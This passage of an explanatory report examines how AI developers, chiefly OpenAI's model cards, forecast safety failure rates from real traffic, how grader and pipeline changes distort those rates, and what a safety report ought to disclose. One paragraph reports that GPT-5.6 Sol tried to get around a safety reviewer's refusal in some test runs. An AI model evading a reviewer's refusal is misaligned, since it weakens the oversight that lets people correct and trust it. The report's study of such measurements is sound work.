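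In July, the GPT-5.6 card gave readers more information. OpenAI reported the predicted change from GPT-5.5 in each category, tested which changes were too large to be chance, and measured the error in its replay. It also said that the sample left out multimodal conversations and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement.

OpenAI has done less to compare its forecasts with what happened later:

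| Forecast | Later comparison with real traffic |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | Williams and colleagues made one, after revising the replay |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | OpenAI judged a fair comparison infeasible because its pipeline had changed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | None in the model-safety and alignment chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card (September) |

In July, OpenAI said it would prioritise making these comparisons possible in future cards. The GPT-6 Astra card contains a new forecast, but it covers coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI describes it as more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it, so it can't replace the ChatGPT figures.

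In October, OpenAI followed with two cards for other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Their model-safety chapters have headings for hard prompts but none for a forecast from ordinary traffic. It is less clear whether OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, checks any earlier forecast. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has no heading on the subject, but it deliberately skips routine material, so this is weak evidence that the card has no such check.

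None of this is evidence about what Anthropic and Google publish. An equivalent figure for Claude or Gemini would need to combine ordinary traffic with a failure rate. Scores on hard prompts aren't weighted by traffic, and Anthropic's *Economic Index* gives usage shares without failure rates.

### Why the two harassment forecasts can't be compared

Measurement drift is a change in a reported rate that comes from how the developer measures it. It contributed to the 6.5-fold fall in the harassment forecasts discussed earlier, from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July card contains enough information to estimate how much of that fall is unrelated to the new model.

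OpenAI ran both models through the new pipeline and found that sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The rise was statistically significant on Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts. If the two simulations were the same size, a rise that small would be significant only with roughly 90,000 or more replies from each model.

With that many replies, harassment would also have shown a significant fall if the new pipeline had estimated GPT-5.5's rate at about 20 per 100,000 or higher. It showed no significant change, so the new estimate must have been below about 20, compared with 56 from the old pipeline. This difference, a factor of at least 2.8, must come from the changes to the pipeline or from the traffic, since the April forecast replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and the July forecast replayed GPT-5.5 conversations.

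Category definitions can change too. In the GPT-5.6 card's hard-prompt tests, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category because they overlapped. Graders can also misapply a policy that hasn't changed. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low hard-prompt score for hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

Small revisions to a test can have a similar effect. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of test runs. Less than three weeks later, Sol's rate was 7.3% on a slightly updated version of the test. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate on the updated version was 4.3%. Comparing Luna's rate with Sol's old one would make the two models look almost equally well behaved, but on the updated version Sol's rate was 1.7 times as high as Luna's.

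### Running the old and new methods on the same sample

A developer that changes its method can measure the effect by running the old and new versions on the same conversations, ideally changing one part at a time. In this example, the first and last rates are OpenAI's, the middle two are invented, and all four rows are assumed to use the same conversations.

| Model | Replay software | Grader | Harassment violations per 100,000 |
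|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Old | Old | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | Old | New | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | New | New | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | New | New | 8.6 |

The new grader reduces the rate by a factor of 4, the new replay software by 1.6 and the new model by 1.05. Together these account for the whole 6.5-fold fall, but only the last factor is an improvement in the model.

For the second row, the developer can regrade the old replies, but it must do so while it still has them and can run both graders. Each time the method changes, it should publish the results of both methods for at least one model. A reader can then estimate an older figure's equivalent under the new method by multiplying it by the ratio of the new result to the old. The ratio is only approximate for other models, because a new grader may be stricter about some kinds of reply than others.

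Comparing one simulation with another, as OpenAI did in July, cancels only biases that affect both models equally. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspected its de-identification process, which removes personal details from conversations. The process may have led the grader to flag fabrications that weren't there, possibly more often for one model than the other. Having people read a sample of flagged replies from each model would help detect this.

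The developer also needs the old grader to check an old forecast. Running it on real conversations with the new model gives a result that is comparable with the published number. Redoing the forecast with the new pipeline and comparing it with newly graded traffic would test whether the current method works, but it wouldn't show whether the number readers relied on was right.

### When outsiders can't tell which system the developer tested

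An estimate can also expire without anyone outside the company noticing, because the developer has changed the product. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined public documentation from seven model developers and six companies that host models. It asked whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that people actually use. None of the 13 fully met the standard, which has three parts:

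- a version number for the system that the developer evaluated
- an identifier, visible through the API, for the version now in use
- a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the earlier safety claims

The same audit tested some live systems and found that behaviour could vary between services hosting the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated testing. Without version information, outsiders couldn't tell what caused the differences.

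The audit covered only public documents, so it would have missed any complete records that providers keep internally or share with large customers. But a member of the public who reads a safety rate from March can't check whether it still applies to the system running in June.

### A reporting checklist with an example

The entries below are for the invented assistant from the first section, with a rate of 9 failures per 100,000 responses.

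| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Version 12.3, the identifier that the API also returns |
| Sampling window | 2 to 29 November 2026, 50,000 responses a week |
| Excluded traffic | Business accounts, API use and users who opted out: 40% of all responses |
| Group weights and rates | Everyday: 98.9% of traffic, 4 failures in 197,800 responses. Sensitive: 1.0%, 4 in 2,000. Harmful-intent: 0.1%, 10 in 200 |
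| Grader | Version 4, applying the policy of 1 October. It flagged 25 responses, and people confirmed 18 as failures. Missed failures not measured |
| Safeguards | On: these are the responses that users received |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of 5 to 14 per 100,000 |
| Expected drift | Up to 1 per 100,000 a week, judging by the past six months |
| Events that void the estimate | A new model, system prompt, filter or tool; a working jailbreak in public circulation |
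| Next refresh | 28 December 2026. Weights and the harmful-intent rate every Monday, the latter from a separate sample |
| Last forecast | Forecast for November: 6 per 100,000. Outcome: 9, an error of 1.5×. With 12 and 18 failures, chance could explain it |

These entries let a reader work out how far to trust the estimate on any given day. When the window closes on 29 November, the average response in it is two weeks old, so drift may already have put the estimate off by 2 per 100,000. By 28 December, the error from drift could reach 6 per 100,000, or two-thirds of the estimate, not counting sampling error.

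The excluded traffic adds uncertainty. If responses outside the sample failed three times as often as those inside it, the rate for the whole service would be about 16 instead of 9.

A voiding event ends an estimate even if its refresh date hasn't arrived. If the developer changes a filter on 10 December, the estimate expires that day, and the developer should note this on the page. A dated change log is a good place to do so. OpenAI keeps one for the GPT-6 Astra card and used it in September to report that a misconfiguration had affected some of the model's health scores.

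### What readers can conclude when items are missing

Readers can sometimes work out a missing item from other information. For example, the GPT-5.6 forecast used GPT-5.5 conversations. The GPT-5.5 card came out on 23 April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July, so the conversations were probably no more than 11 weeks old when OpenAI published the forecast. The conversations were between 8 and 19 weeks old by the time GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship on 3 September.

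Other gaps limit what the number can support:

- If the report doesn't identify the grader, a reader shouldn't compare the rate with one from another report, even from the same developer.
- If it doesn't say whether safeguards were on, the rate could describe the product or, like OpenAI's March and April forecasts, the model alone.
- If it gives no group weights, nobody outside the company can update the total when the request mix changes, or tell whether a small group causes most of the failures.
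- If it gives neither the number of responses nor an error range, a difference between two rare failure rates may be nothing but chance.
- If it describes no earlier forecast, the method has no public record of accuracy for that product. An error of 1.5×, typical of the ChatGPT forecasts, would then be an optimistic assumption.

Many reports will have no expiry date, so a sensible default is to stop treating a rate as current after about ten weeks or at the next model release, whichever comes first. Over roughly ten weeks, about half of the ChatGPT failure rates discussed earlier changed by 1.5× or more. An old rate can still be useful as history, and as a baseline if the developer later publishes a figure measured the same way.

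A developer may leave out an item because it never measured that item or has a good reason to keep it private, so the omission isn't evidence that the developer is hiding a bad result.

### Reasons for withholding traffic shares

Privacy is a weak reason to withhold broad groups' shares of traffic. The fact that 0.1% of an assistant's requests seek harmful help identifies nobody, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. The risk comes from narrow groups, such as self-harm questions in a rare language from one small region, and developers can merge those into larger ones. Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold the conversations themselves, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's sorting and grading unless an auditor gets access.

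The security risk of publishing an estimate depends mostly on how detailed it is. A single rate for all harmful-intent requests helps attackers little. But they would learn what to try from a table showing that one jailbreak method works 30% of the time, or that the filters are weaker in one language. Frequent updates for a narrow group could also reveal whether the developer had noticed a new method. Developers can publish one combined figure for attacks and share the details in confidence with a government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute. Delaying publication would also reduce the risk, but the figures would be less useful to everyone else.

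Developers may also have commercial reasons to withhold traffic shares. The shares could show competitors which uses are growing, and those for a narrow group of API requests might reveal a single customer's usage. These concerns are weaker for broad groups in consumer products, because OpenAI and Anthropic already publish detailed breakdowns of how people use their assistants. A developer may also fear headlines about how many people ask its product for help with violence, while competitors that publish nothing avoid such coverage. A reporting rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

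A developer that still wants to keep its traffic shares secret can publish each group's contribution to the total, along with an index of how the group's share has changed. In the example, harmful-intent requests contribute 5 of the 9 failures per 100,000. If the index for that group's share rises from 100 in November to 150 in December, readers can multiply the contribution by 1.5 to get 7.5, which raises the total to about 11.5. They can do this without learning that the group makes up 0.1% of traffic or that 5% of the responses to it fail.

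The index corrects only for changes in the request mix, so the developer still has to publish a new contribution when the failure rate changes. It also doesn't help a company that wants to apply its own weights, because the company would need the failure rates themselves.
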